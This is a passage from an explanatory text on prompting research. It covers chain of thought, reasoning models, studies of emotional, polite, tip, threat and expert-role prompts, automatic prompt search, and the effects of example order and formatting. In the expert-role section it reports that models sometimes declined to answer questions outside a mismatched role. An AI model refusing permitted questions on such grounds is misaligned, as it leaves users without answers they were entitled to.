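Within two years people were using chain of thought for almost any task that seemed to need reasoning. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, checked whether this was justified. They went through 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answers, in 1,218 experiments. Chain of thought brought an average gain of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as tracking objects or sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks combined, average accuracy was 56.8 per cent with chain of thought and 56.1 without it.

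Sprague and colleagues also ran their own tests, with 14 models on 20 datasets, because published results may favour a popular method. As in the published results, step-by-step reasoning helped most with mathematics. It raised scores by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a harder benchmark, but made little or no difference on tests of common sense, language understanding or reading. Sprague and colleagues call a problem symbolic if it fits a natural and widely accepted formal system. Calculating 12 × 4 is symbolic in this sense, but a question about where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day is not, although answering it takes some thought.

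"To CoT or not to CoT?" (2024) split results on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions in many subjects, by whether the question or the model's output contained an equals sign. Cases with an equals sign accounted for as much as 95 per cent of the gain from chain of thought. This measure is a little circular, since a model is more likely to write an equals sign when a question calls for calculation. But it still shows that steps without any equation added almost nothing on this benchmark.

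Step-by-step reasoning produced a significant gain for 10 of the 14 models on StrategyQA and for six on MuSR, a set of long puzzles that includes murder mysteries. Both benchmarks have questions designed to need several steps. Reasoning in steps can therefore help with some non-mathematical tasks even though the average gain across them is near zero, so someone with a particular task still has to test it.

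Sprague and colleagues then tested which part of a solution the steps improve. Models turned each GSM8K problem into a short Python program, which served as a plan. The model then answered immediately, worked through the plan step by step, or had a computer run the program. On many datasets, the plan alone accounted for little of the gain. Models did better when they also worked through the plan step by step, and in most cases better still when a computer ran it. This suggests that chain of thought mainly helps a model keep track of intermediate results, though an ordinary program usually does this better for calculations.

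Chain of thought also uses more computation than a direct answer because the model produces more tokens. Sprague and colleagues argue that a fair comparison would give both methods the same computation, for example by combining several direct answers. For this reason, they did not count the 0.7-point gain on other tasks as a success.

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for tasks where step-by-step reasoning does harm. They chose six kinds of task from psychology in which people do worse when they deliberate. Chain of thought lowered models' accuracy in three of them: recognising faces, learning categories that have exceptions, and learning statistical patterns without being told the rule.

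An artificial grammar is the standard example of that last kind. Participants see strings of letters that follow a hidden rule, then judge whether new strings follow it. Those who try to put the rule into words tend to do worse than those who go by overall impression. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) draws on this finding to suggest that tests of implicit bias may rely on the same kind of pattern learning, so reasoning could change a model's results on them too.

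The human comparison predicted some failures, which most prompting advice cannot do. But it is an imperfect guide, since three of the six tasks did not show the same clear drop. Models and people have different limits. For instance, a person may struggle to remember a long list, while a model still has the whole list in its prompt.

### How developers trained the steps in

In 2022 a model usually answered directly unless the prompt encouraged steps, but by 2024 ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 wrote steps by default when given a reasoning problem. Sprague and colleagues therefore had to ask explicitly for direct answers, with phrases such as "immediately generate the answer", and they checked where in each output the answer appeared. The 2024 experiments thus measure how much worse a model does when it has to answer at once. This difference can be large even if the sentence "Let's think step by step"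 has no effect.

Chat models showed this change early. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), which was later expanded to include ChatGPT, tested models on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The ChatGPT models did far better than earlier ones and wrote out their reasoning without being asked. They still solved most of the puzzles when the prompt demanded the shortest possible answer with no explanation. So their training had improved their direct answers as well as teaching them to write out steps routinely.

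Zelikman, Wu and colleagues published *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner), a method for training a model on its own reasoning steps, in March 2022, two months before Kojima and colleagues published their sentence. They gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, a few worked examples and had it write steps and an answer for each training question. They kept the steps that led to the correct answer. When the model failed, they gave it the correct answer as a hint and asked for steps leading to it. They then trained the original model on the collected solutions and repeated the process with the improved model.

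Training GPT-J on reasoning steps that led to correct answers gave it 72.5 per cent accuracy on CommonsenseQA, compared with 60.0 per cent after training on answers alone. By contrast, asking text-davinci-002 for steps had lowered its accuracy on the same benchmark. The training method filters out steps that lead to wrong answers, while prompting does not. But the filter checks only the final answer, so the training data also includes bad arguments that happen to reach a correct answer.

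OpenAI took step-by-step reasoning further with o1 in September 2024. *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) described a large-scale reinforcement learning process that taught the model to use its chain of thought productively, and reported that accuracy rose with both more of this training and more time to think before answering. On the 2024 AIME, a demanding mathematics competition for school pupils, o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems with one attempt each, while the earlier GPT-4o solved 12 per cent. OpenAI published few details of the method, so outsiders could not tell how much each part of the training contributed to the gain.

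*DeepSeek-R1*, published in January 2025, describes R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made from a base model by reinforcement learning, without first training it on human-written solutions. The model wrote several solutions to each problem. A program rewarded correct final answers and the right layout, and training made the rewarded outputs more probable. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. Its solutions grew longer during training, and it began to recheck earlier steps, although nobody had written rules for doing so.

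This process still used prompting. DeepSeek's researchers trained R1-Zero with a fixed prompt that instructed it to reason before answering. For R1, they first trained the base model on thousands of long worked solutions. They collected some of these by few-shot prompting with a long chain of thought as the example, so the 2022 technique was now a way to produce training data. Both STaR and R1-Zero depended on questions whose answers a program can check, which helps explain why this kind of training advanced fastest in mathematics and programming.

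DeepSeek's researchers reported that R1 was sensitive to prompts and that few-shot prompts, which include examples, consistently lowered its performance. They advised users to describe the problem directly, without examples, and to specify the form of the answer. They did not explain why examples lowered performance. Short human solutions may lead the model away from the longer style of reasoning it has learned, but this is only a guess.

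### What the request adds to newer models

In June 2025, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School published *Prompting Science Report 2*, which tested the request to reason step by step on newer models. They used GPQA Diamond, 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are difficult even for people with doctorates in other fields, and asked each question many times.

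For models not trained as reasoning models, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised average accuracy by a small amount. The gain was smallest in models that tended to write out steps unprompted. For reasoning models the benefit was marginal at best, and answers took 20 to 80 per cent longer. A gain of a point or two is probably not worth waiting 50 per cent longer, unless a single mistake would be very serious.

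Asking for steps also made some models less consistent. Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each. Without steps, it gets one right every time and the other twice, for an average of 60 per cent. With steps, it gets the first right nine times and the second six times. The average rises to 75 per cent, but the model no longer gets either question right every time. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues saw this kind of trade-off, in which steps improved the average but introduced occasional errors on questions the model would otherwise have answered correctly.

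GPQA Diamond covers only one type of question, so these results don't show what the request does for writing, planning or everyday advice. They also come from models of early 2025. Like every experiment described so far, they can establish a prompt's average effect for certain models on certain questions, but not how long that effect will last. Kojima and colleagues measured a large, real gain in 2022, but nobody could have predicted from their results that developers would soon make the sentence almost redundant.

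Worked examples also lost some of their advantage. In 2022, examples with steps beat the instruction to think step by step, used alone, by 14 points on MultiArith with text-davinci-002. In 2024, Sprague and colleagues found that the two approaches performed similarly across their datasets. The later models could apparently lay out a solution without an example.

Developers' advice changed accordingly. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* (2025) tells users not to ask its reasoning models to think step by step or explain their reasoning, since the models already reason before answering. It recommends trying a prompt without examples first and adding some only if the task needs them. Anthropic's *Extended thinking tips* (2025) advises users to start with general instructions to think hard about a task and to avoid prescribing each step, though it still describes worked examples as useful. DeepSeek's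 warning against few-shot prompts therefore doesn't apply to all reasoning models. Examples can also show the form an answer should take, which a model cannot always infer from the question.

### Reasoning switched on and off

Some newer models let the user turn the long chain of thought on or off, so researchers can compare the same model with and without it. This comparison differs from Wharton's experiment, which added a request to the prompt, because the switch controls a trained way of working. But it is still relevant to the older question of which tasks benefit from written steps.

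*SyntaxBench* (October 2026) tests models on tasks that depend on individual characters, such as finding the longest string in a list or recognising a palindrome. Given one solved example, Qwen3.6-27B scored higher with reasoning turned off (0.899 out of 1) than with it on. Turning reasoning on or off made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B on four tasks where it already scored close to the maximum. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 found the longest string 99.8 per cent of the time after four examples. That model always reasons, so there is no score without reasoning for comparison, and the result is weak evidence that reasoning caused its success.

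Results on common-sense questions were also mixed. In *BrainBench* (2026), extended reasoning helped with questions about social intent, where a model has to look beyond the literal meaning of a remark. It hurt performance on some questions about naive physics and on trick questions about what a phrase refers to. On these, the model sometimes began with the correct answer and changed it to a wrong one as it reasoned. Kojima and colleagues saw much the same thing in 2022 with the toy car.

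*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy often rises with the length of the reasoning and then falls. On trivial problems, reasoning models can write tens or even hundreds of times as much as other models for hardly any gain. Long reasoning may not be the cause of the fall in accuracy, because harder questions tend to produce both longer chains of thought and more mistakes.

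A better test is to limit the length of the reasoning and see whether accuracy improves. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) did this with theory-of-mind questions, which ask what a person in a story knows or believes. Longer reasoning was associated with failure, and capping reasoning tokens reduced the problem, so at least some of the extra text seems to have been harmful. The models also tended to start from the answer options and then find reasons for one. Making them reason before matching their conclusion to an option helped.

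## Tests of popular advice and of prompts found by machine

By 2023 "Let's think step by step" was one of many phrases that users recommended to each other. They also advised telling the model that a career depended on the answer, saying please, offering a tip, making a threat, or beginning with "You are a world-class expert". Users reported successes with each of these, and experiments supported a few. But tests on more models and questions have mostly found average effects close to zero.

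### Appeals to emotion

*Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes EmotionPrompt, a method of adding sentences such as "This is very important to my career" to the end of ordinary prompts. The researchers wrote 11 of these sentences, based on psychological research into what motivates people, and tested them on six models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. They reported a relative improvement of 8 per cent on 24 fairly simple language tasks from the Instruction Induction collection, and of 115 per cent on 21 harder tasks from the BIG-Bench benchmark.

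The second figure, 115 per cent, seems to be the average of two relative gains, one of 17 per cent and one of 213 per cent from a score barely above guessing. On the BIG-Bench scale, 0 is the score for guessing and 100 is the score of a human expert. With the original prompts, the six models averaged 10.16. With an emotional sentence they averaged 10.61, a gain of 4 per cent, or 11.92, a gain of 17 per cent, if only the best of the 11 sentences counted. In the other comparison, prompts written by a search program scored 2.39 alone and 7.47 with the best sentence, a gain of 213 per cent.

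The 8 per cent figure also matches the results for the best sentences. When all 11 sentences were weighted equally, average accuracy on Instruction Induction without solved examples rose from 51.65 to 51.98 per cent, and three of the six models, including GPT-4, did slightly worse. The sentence that did best on BIG-Bench also asked for a confidence score and a brief explanation of the answer, so its success may have had little to do with emotion.

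Li and colleagues also tested truthfulness, with a benchmark of 817 questions that tend to draw false answers. ChatGPT's answers became both more truthful and more informative on average. But when the researchers asked the open model Vicuna whether it was sure and suggested another look, 100 per cent of its answers counted as true and 0 per cent as informative, which is possible because an answer with no content cannot be false. They also had 106 people rate GPT-4's answers to 30 questions, and answers to the emotional prompts scored 10.9 per cent higher. GPT-4 answered each question only once per kind of prompt, so even with many raters, the test gives little idea of what it would write on another attempt.

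Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, tested newer models (Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2) on six benchmarks, including GSM8K, medical exam questions and a test of social understanding. They preceded each question with a sentence in which the user expressed one of six emotions, such as fear or anger. The added sentence usually changed accuracy little. Accuracy varied more on questions about social situations, where a speaker's feelings could plausibly bear on the answer. On the medical questions, going from "I am angry" to "I am extremely angry" made only a modest further difference, and sentences written by four graduate students produced the same overall pattern as those written by GPT-4o.

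The sentences in the 2026 experiment describe the user's mood, whereas in 2023 Li and colleagues used sentences that, for example, encouraged the model or asked whether it was sure. The 2026 experiment therefore does not repeat the earlier one, but it is evidence against the general idea that emotional wording improves answers.

### Politeness and the choice of pass mark

Studies of politeness contradict each other. Early ones associated rude prompts with worse answers, but Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, found the opposite when they tested ChatGPT-4o on 50 questions, each written in five tones. Accuracy was 80.8 per cent with very polite prompts and 84.8 per cent with very rude ones. The gap amounts to two questions out of 50, so it is weak evidence of how tone would affect a different set.

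Two months later, *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) tested prompts in different tones on GPT, Gemini and Llama models. Very rude prompts did worse than neutral or very polite ones in 27 of 36 comparisons, but few of the differences were statistically significant. GPT's accuracy on philosophy questions was 3.1 points lower with very rude prompts and 2.2 points lower with very polite ones than with neutral ones. Gemini's accuracy hardly changed with tone.

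Politeness may affect the style of an answer more than its correctness. In *No Universal Courtesy*, Kumar (2026) scored 22,500 prompt-response pairs in three languages for qualities such as clarity, depth and toxicity. Polite prompts raised average quality by up to 11 per cent, though not in every language or model.

The Wharton group tested politeness in its first report, before testing the request for step-by-step reasoning in its second. For *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, March 2025), the group asked GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond 100 times with each prompt. The temperature was zero, but answers can still vary at that setting because small numerical differences in how a company's servers run a model may change a token.

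One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another began "I order you to answer the following question". The standard prompt for this benchmark also included an instruction to write "The correct answer is", followed by the answer. Another version omitted that instruction.

The researchers put each question to a model 100 times and used three pass marks: 100 correct answers, at least 90, and at least 51. GPT-4o with the standard prompt passed about 30 per cent of the questions at the strictest mark, 36 per cent at the middle one and 47 per cent at the lowest. So a company that wants no mistakes would judge the same model much more harshly than one that plans to take a majority vote over repeated answers.

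The pass mark also affects how well a prompt appears to work. The table shows how many percentage points the share of questions passed fell without the format instruction.

| Correct answers needed out of 100 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.6 | 12.1 |
| 90 | 5.6 | 10.1 |
| 51 | 1.5 | −1.5 |

The top row shows that the format instruction made both models noticeably more reliable on questions they could usually answer, although the bottom row alone would suggest it was useless.

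Meincke and colleagues also write that at the strictest mark neither model did significantly better than guessing, which they put at 25 per cent because each question has four options. This comparison is too harsh on the models, because a guesser would pass 25 per cent of the questions only by giving the same answer to a question all 100 times. A guesser who chose afresh each time would have practically no chance of passing any.

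"Please" and "I order you" produced similar overall results. Only one of six comparisons (two models at three pass marks) was statistically significant. In that one, GPT-4o-mini's pass rate at the lowest mark was 6.6 points higher with "Please". GPT-4o's pass rate at the same mark was 4 points higher with "I order you", but that difference could be due to chance.

### Large changes behind a small average

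GPT-4o's accuracy on single questions sometimes depended heavily on which of the two openings was used. Over 100 attempts per question, accuracy was 61 points higher with one opening on one question and 63 points higher with the other opening on another. Meincke and colleagues list the ten largest differences in each direction. Together, these twenty differences change the average over all 198 questions by less than half a point, because the gains on some questions nearly cancel the losses on others.

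Some of these differences could be luck. If GPT-4o has a 50% chance of getting a question right, the difference between two sets of 100 attempts has a standard error of about 7 points. Among 198 questions, the largest difference from chance alone might be about 20 points. The smallest differences on the list, 22 and 23 points, are therefore not very convincing, but a difference of 60 points is far too large to be luck of this kind.

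Wording can therefore affect answers to individual questions even when its average effect is near zero. When two answers are almost equally probable, a small change of wording may be enough to change which one the model gives, and the direction of the change need not depend on politeness. To benefit, a user would have to know in advance which opening suits which question, but Meincke and colleagues could not explain why one opening did better on a particular question.

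### Tips and threats

In late 2023, users on X reported that GPT-4 wrote longer answers when offered a tip. Tipping soon became standard advice, though a longer answer isn't necessarily a better one. In May 2025, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said on a podcast that models tend to do better if you threaten them.

The third Wharton report, published in August 2025, tested tips and threats on GPQA Diamond and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Neither generally had a significant effect on overall accuracy, though individual questions again showed large, unpredictable differences. Each question in these benchmarks has one correct option, so the results don't show whether a promised tip makes a model write a longer essay or a more complete program, which is closer to what the first users had noticed.

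### Expert roles

Both users and AI companies have advised giving the model a role, or persona. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, guidance from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic has often encouraged prompts that cast the model as a maths teacher or a tax expert. This could plausibly help a system that continues text, because a page written by a tax expert probably contains fewer mistakes about tax than a page by somebody else.

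In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested 162 roles on 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The roles included occupations such as lawyer and software engineer, family members, and "AI assistant". Later versions of the paper cover nine open models from four families, the most recent being Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models from 2024. No role did significantly better than a prompt without one, and some did worse. Roles that matched the subject of the question did slightly better than other roles. None of the 162 roles had a significant effect on either the 7- or the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

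A study of roles also has to separate the effect of the role from the effect of changing the wording. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) describes a control that uses 29 paraphrases of "helpful assistant" written by GPT-4. If accuracy varies as much among the paraphrases as it does between roles such as engineer and poet, the variation is due to prompt sensitivity rather than the role.

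Zheng and colleagues also found that accuracy rose a great deal if they picked the best role for each question after seeing the results. This gain is less impressive than it sounds, because 162 roles give a model up to 162 chances to reach the correct option, much as re-rolling gave AI Dungeon players extra chances of a good answer. When they used a program to choose the role in advance, its choices were often no better than random.

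Zhao and colleagues had more success with emotions by choosing one for each question. They ran the training questions from five benchmarks with each of the six emotions, recorded which versions led to correct answers, and trained a small network to choose an emotion based on the text of a new question. They report that this gave more reliable gains than using a fixed emotion or none. So the changes that emotions cause on single questions may not be entirely random. But the method needs a large set of questions with known answers, which an ordinary user doesn't have.

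The fourth Wharton report tested expert roles again, on six models. It used nearly 200 doctoral-level questions from one test and 300 similarly hard ones from another, covering science, engineering and law. Each question was attempted 25 times. According to Knowledge at Wharton's summary, expert roles didn't consistently improve results, even when a "physics expert" answered physics questions. The few gains were small and limited to particular models. Telling the model to answer like a toddler lowered accuracy in four of the six. When the expert role didn't match the question, models sometimes declined to answer on the grounds that they lacked the expertise, in some cases in more than 10 of the 25 attempts.

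Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, told the magazine that people had expected roles to help, "but it matters less today". Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that roles did little to improve answers to factual questions from the models of 2023 and 2024 either.

### How a program searches for prompts

If nobody can predict which wording will work, a program can try many. Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) described one such program, Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*. Suppose the task is to give the second letter of a word. APE gives a language model a few solved examples, such as "table" with the answer "a" and "storm" with the answer "t", and prompts it to guess the instruction. The model generates many candidates. Some will be right, while others will be vague or wrong, such as "Write a letter from the word."

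The program then puts each candidate instruction in front of a small sample of questions, runs the model and counts the correct answers. To save computation, it drops those with low scores and tests only the rest on more questions. In an optional round, a model writes variations on the best candidates and the program scores those too. It then returns the instruction with the highest score. Zhou and colleagues also tried scoring instructions by the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, because this score can differ between two bad instructions even if neither produces a correct answer.

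APE's instructions matched or beat human-written ones on all 24 Instruction Induction tasks. The average over the middle half of the results was 0.810 for APE's instructions and 0.749 for the human-written ones. These scores came from questions that APE hadn't used in its search. Further rounds of search improved the results little, since the best instruction usually stayed the same.

OPRO, short for Optimization by Prompting, relies much more on repeated rounds. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave the proposing model some sample problems and a list of earlier instructions with their scores, from worst to best. The model wrote up to eight new instructions, and the program scored them and included the results in the list for the next round. The search resembles what a patient user does by hand, but with a written record of every attempt. In an experiment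 with PaLM 2-L, a base model from Google, OPRO found the now famous instruction "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." The table gives accuracy on GSM8K test questions.

| Instruction | Source | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step. | OPRO | 80.2 |
| Break this down. | OPRO | 79.9 |
| Let's think step by step. | Kojima and colleagues | 71.8 |
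| "Let's work this out in a step by step way", plus a clause about making sure of the answer | APE | 58.8 |
| No instruction | baseline | 34.0 |

With more than a thousand test questions, the standard error is about one point, so the eight-point lead over Kojima and colleagues' sentence is real for this model. The prompt in the second row, "Break this down.", did almost as well without mentioning breathing. Press and social media accounts that credited the deep breath overlooked this result.

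Later search programs use more information than a score. *GEPA* (2025) describes a program in which a model reads whole attempts at a task, including the reasoning and any use of tools, and writes down what went wrong before it proposes a new prompt. Besides the prompt with the best average, the program draws on prompts that do well where others fail, and combines what they contain. GEPA outperformed MIPROv2, the leading prompt-search program at the time, by more than 10 per cent, with a gain of 12 per cent in accuracy on the 2025 AIME. That competition has only 30 problems a year, so that gain alone would be modest evidence. GEPA also beat a form of reinforcement learning that used 24,000 attempts to train the model's weights.

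### The best of forty prompts

A search that keeps the highest-scoring prompt will sometimes choose one that was only lucky. Suppose forty prompts all have a true accuracy of 50 per cent, meaning that each would get half of an endless supply of similar questions right, and each is tested independently on 100 questions. The standard error of a score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points, so a score of 60 is two standard errors above the true accuracy. A given prompt has only a 2.8 per cent chance of scoring 60 or more, but the chance that at least one of the forty does so is 1 − (1 − 0.028)⁴⁰, or about 68 per cent.

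Suppose forty prompts each have a true accuracy of 50 per cent, and their scores are measured with a standard error of 5 points. The highest of forty independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest score will be about 50 + 2.16 × 5 ≈ 61 per cent. A researcher who reports this score will seem to have found an improvement of 11 points, although all forty prompts are equally good. With 11 candidates, the number of sentences in EmotionPrompt, the highest score is still expected to be about 1.6 standard errors above the mean.

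A held-out test set, made up of questions that played no part in choosing the winner, removes the illusion. On 100 new questions, the winner will score about 50 per cent on average, with a standard error of 5 points. On 1,000 new questions, the standard error falls to 1.6 points, so a score of 61 would be almost impossible. The researcher must test only the chosen prompt and the baseline, because testing all forty prompts and reporting the highest score would inflate the result again.

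Luck can also hide a real improvement. Suppose one of the forty prompts has a true accuracy of 60 per cent and the other 39 remain at 50. The highest score among the 39 will average nearly 61 per cent, so the better prompt will score highest slightly less than half the time. With 1,000 questions per prompt, it would almost always score highest.

Real searches usually test all the prompts on the same questions, which makes the bonus smaller because an easy set of questions raises all the scores together. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, for example, Battle and Gollapudi (2024) wrote 60 system prompts by combining phrases such as "You are highly intelligent" and "This will be fun!", and tested them on up to 100 GSM8K questions. When Llama 2-70B reasoned step by step on 100 questions, its scores ranged only from 62 to 70 per cent, whereas scores from forty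 independent tests would typically span more than 20 points. Across their three models, they found no phrase that always helped, and concluded that "the only real trend may be no trend".

### The Star Trek prompt

Battle and Gollapudi then had each model search for its own prompts. Using 50 questions, Llama 2-70B produced a system prompt that asked a starship's command to "plot a course through this turbulence and locate the source of the anomaly" and required the answer to begin with "Captain's Log, Stardate". They described this as their highest-scoring automatic prompt. They also joked that a fondness for Star Trek seemed to make the model better at mathematics, and the joke spread more widely than the results.

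Battle and Gollapudi tested the prompts on questions that the search had not used. The table gives the percentage of questions that Llama 2-70B solved. The last column gives its score on the new questions with no system prompt.

| Questions in the search | Found prompt, search questions | Found prompt, new questions | No system prompt, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| 25 | 60 | 64 | 64 |
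| 50 (Star Trek) | 66 | 52 | 60 |
| 100 | 61 | 60 | 63 |

Llama 2-70B solved 26 of 50 new problems with the Star Trek prompt and 30 with an empty system prompt. With so few questions, this isn't good evidence that the Star Trek prompt does harm, but it gives no reason to think that it helps. None of the prompts that the model found for itself did better than the empty one on new questions.

Battle and Gollapudi drew a more favourable conclusion because they compared the automatic prompts with the best of their hand-written ones. With 100 questions, the best hand-written prompt scored 70 per cent on the questions used to choose it and 39 per cent on others, so the automatic prompt's 60 per cent on new questions looked good by comparison. The 31-point fall is far larger than expected from choosing among 60 such similar prompts, and probably has another cause as well.

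The content of the automatic prompts often seems to have been irrelevant. One that Mistral-7B found for itself was an instruction to say whether the sum of two numbers was even or odd. With this prompt, the model scored 39 per cent on new, unrelated word problems, compared with 35 per cent with no system prompt, a difference that could again be due to luck.

### Whether the prompts work on other models

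APE, Zhou and colleagues' search method, found the sentence that begins "Let's work this out", which improved on Kojima and colleagues' sentence for an instruction-tuned GPT-3. On PaLM 2-L, APE's sentence scored 13 points lower than Kojima and colleagues' sentence. Both sentences ask for steps and both easily beat an empty prompt, so asking for steps still helped on the new model, but the advantage of APE's wording did not carry over.

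The "deep breath" instruction also did little for a different model. When Battle and Gollapudi added only "Take a deep breath and think carefully" to prompts that already led Llama 2-70B through the problem step by step, the score on 100 questions rose from 63 to 64 per cent. "This will be fun!" raised it to 66. Yang and colleagues do report that OPRO's instructions helped on other benchmarks of the same kind, but that concerns transfer to new questions rather than to a new model.

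The search also depends on the model that proposes the prompts. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) tests the method with Gemini Pro and three sizes of Llama 2, over 100 rounds. *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025) calls OPRO strongly model-dependent and notes that smaller models have difficulty using a long history of earlier attempts. So it is safest to treat a prompt found by machine as specific to one model and one task, and to run the search again when either changes.

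### Instructions that do matter

The wording of a prompt still matters when it specifies the form of the answer. In the first Wharton report, an instruction about form improved reliability more than any choice between "please" and "I order you". Battle and Gollapudi had hoped to do without solved examples, but their models kept writing several sentences where a program needed a single number. They needed at least four examples to get the right form reliably. Specifying the form gives the model information it can't get from the question, namely what the reader or program will accept.

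Roles can supply information of this kind too. Meincke calls them "still immensely useful" for shaping the tone and presentation of a response. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions doesn't measure either of these. A request to explain a diagnosis as a doctor would to a frightened patient specifies the audience and the style, even if it adds nothing to the model's knowledge of medicine.

Missing facts matter most. The fourth Wharton report recommends that organisations focus more on how they frame a task, what material they give the model and how they check the results. If the muffin problem left out the price of a coffee, offering the model a tip, threatening it or telling it to take a deep breath could not make up for the omission. Adding the price would make the problem solvable.

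## Experiments that change the examples, their order or their format

Tests of popular advice mostly compare whole prompts. A more precise method is to keep the model and questions the same and change one feature of the prompt. Some changes preserve the meaning, such as reordering the solved examples or deleting a colon, so a large change in the score suggests prompt sensitivity. Other changes, called ablations, damage the meaning, for example by giving the examples wrong answers, so it is surprising if the score stays the same.

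### The order of the examples

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a few film reviews labelled "Positive" or "Negative", followed by a new review. The model's answer was whichever label it gave the higher probability. The test reviews were evenly split between positive and negative, so guessing would score about 50 per cent.

Changing only the order of four examples could raise the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 54.3 to 93.4 per cent. With just two examples, accuracy was 88.5 per cent when a complaint about a Disney sequel came before praise for a quiet independent film, and 51.3 per cent when the praise came first.

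Zhao and colleagues traced such swings to three biases. GPT-3 favoured labels that appeared often in the prompt, labels that appeared near its end, and words that were common in its training data. After three positive examples and then one negative, it answered "Negative" nearly 90 per cent of the time. On a test with 14 equally common topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". The bias towards labels that appear often in the prompt also helps explain why one solved example could be worse than none. On the same test, adding one lowered average accuracy from 36.0 to 25.9 per cent, because the model often just repeated the example's label.

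### Calibration

Each bias mostly shifts the probabilities towards certain labels, so a simple correction can help. Zhao and colleagues kept the examples but replaced the new review with text that has no content, such as "N/A". An unbiased model would give each label 50 per cent. With one two-example prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8 per cent and therefore "Negative" 38.2. They called their correction contextual calibration, and its general form is:

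q = softmax(Wp + b)

Here p is the list of label probabilities for a real review, and q is the corrected list. W is a table of numbers with 1/0.618 and 1/0.382 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and b is zero. The formula therefore divides each label's probability by that label's probability for "N/A". The softmax function turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1, without changing which is largest.

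Suppose a lukewarm review gets 0.58 for "Positive" and 0.42 for "Negative", so the uncorrected answer is "Positive". The correction changes the scores to 0.58/0.618 ≈ 0.94 for "Positive" and 0.42/0.382 ≈ 1.10 for "Negative", and the answer becomes "Negative". For two labels, the correction moves the cut-off for "Positive" from 50 to 61.8 per cent. Zhao and colleagues found that for one sentiment prompt, a cut-off of 68 per cent would have given 94 per cent accuracy. GPT-3's probabilities separated good reviews from bad ones with that prompt, but the usual cut-off of 50 per cent was too low.

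With four examples, calibration raised the 2.7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on film reviews from 59.1 to 79.9 per cent. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 already scored 93.6 per cent on that task and gained less than a point, but its accuracy at sorting news stories by topic rose from 61.0 to 85.9 per cent. The content-free text could be almost anything. In one test, a string of random letters worked slightly better than "N/A". But the method requires the model's probabilities, which a person using a chat product doesn't see. According to the survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), it can also estimate the bias inaccurately when the task involves several sentences, and researchers have since proposed other ways to estimate it.

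In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tried all 24 orders of four examples on versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Some orders gave over 85 per cent accuracy on film reviews and others about 50. Calibration raised the scores of a GPT-2 model but left large differences between orders. Larger models' scores varied less on some tasks. The scores of the largest GPT-3 had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points on film reviews, but 7.3 points when it judged whether a sentence was subjective.

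A good order of examples for one model was often a bad one for another. One order gave 88.7 per cent accuracy with the largest GPT-2 and 51.6 per cent with the next size down. The rankings of the 24 orders were almost uncorrelated between two sizes of GPT-3 (0.05). So users had no general rule to learn, such as "put the positive examples first".

Lu and colleagues therefore looked for a way to choose an order for each model without extra labelled data. They had the model write new inputs and label them using each candidate order, then favoured orders that produced an even mix of labels. They measured evenness by entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of inputs that get each label. For two labels and logarithms to base 2, an even split scores 1 and a 90–10 split scores 0.47. The method gave an average relative improvement of 13 per cent over eleven tasks. Favouring an even mix makes sense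 for balanced tests like theirs, but could mislead on a task where nine inputs in ten really do have the same label.

Order may matter less in prompts with many examples. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that models given hundreds of examples become much less sensitive to the order of the examples. *Order Matters* (2025) cites recent studies suggesting that, when there are only a few examples, their order can have about as much influence as the choice of examples.

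### Colons, capitals and spaces

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, kept the examples and their order fixed and changed only the layout. They wrote rules for generating formats that a reasonable person might use, varying capitals, spacing, the punctuation after words like "Passage" and "Answer", and the numbering of options. They measured the spread, which is the accuracy with the best format minus the accuracy with the worst.

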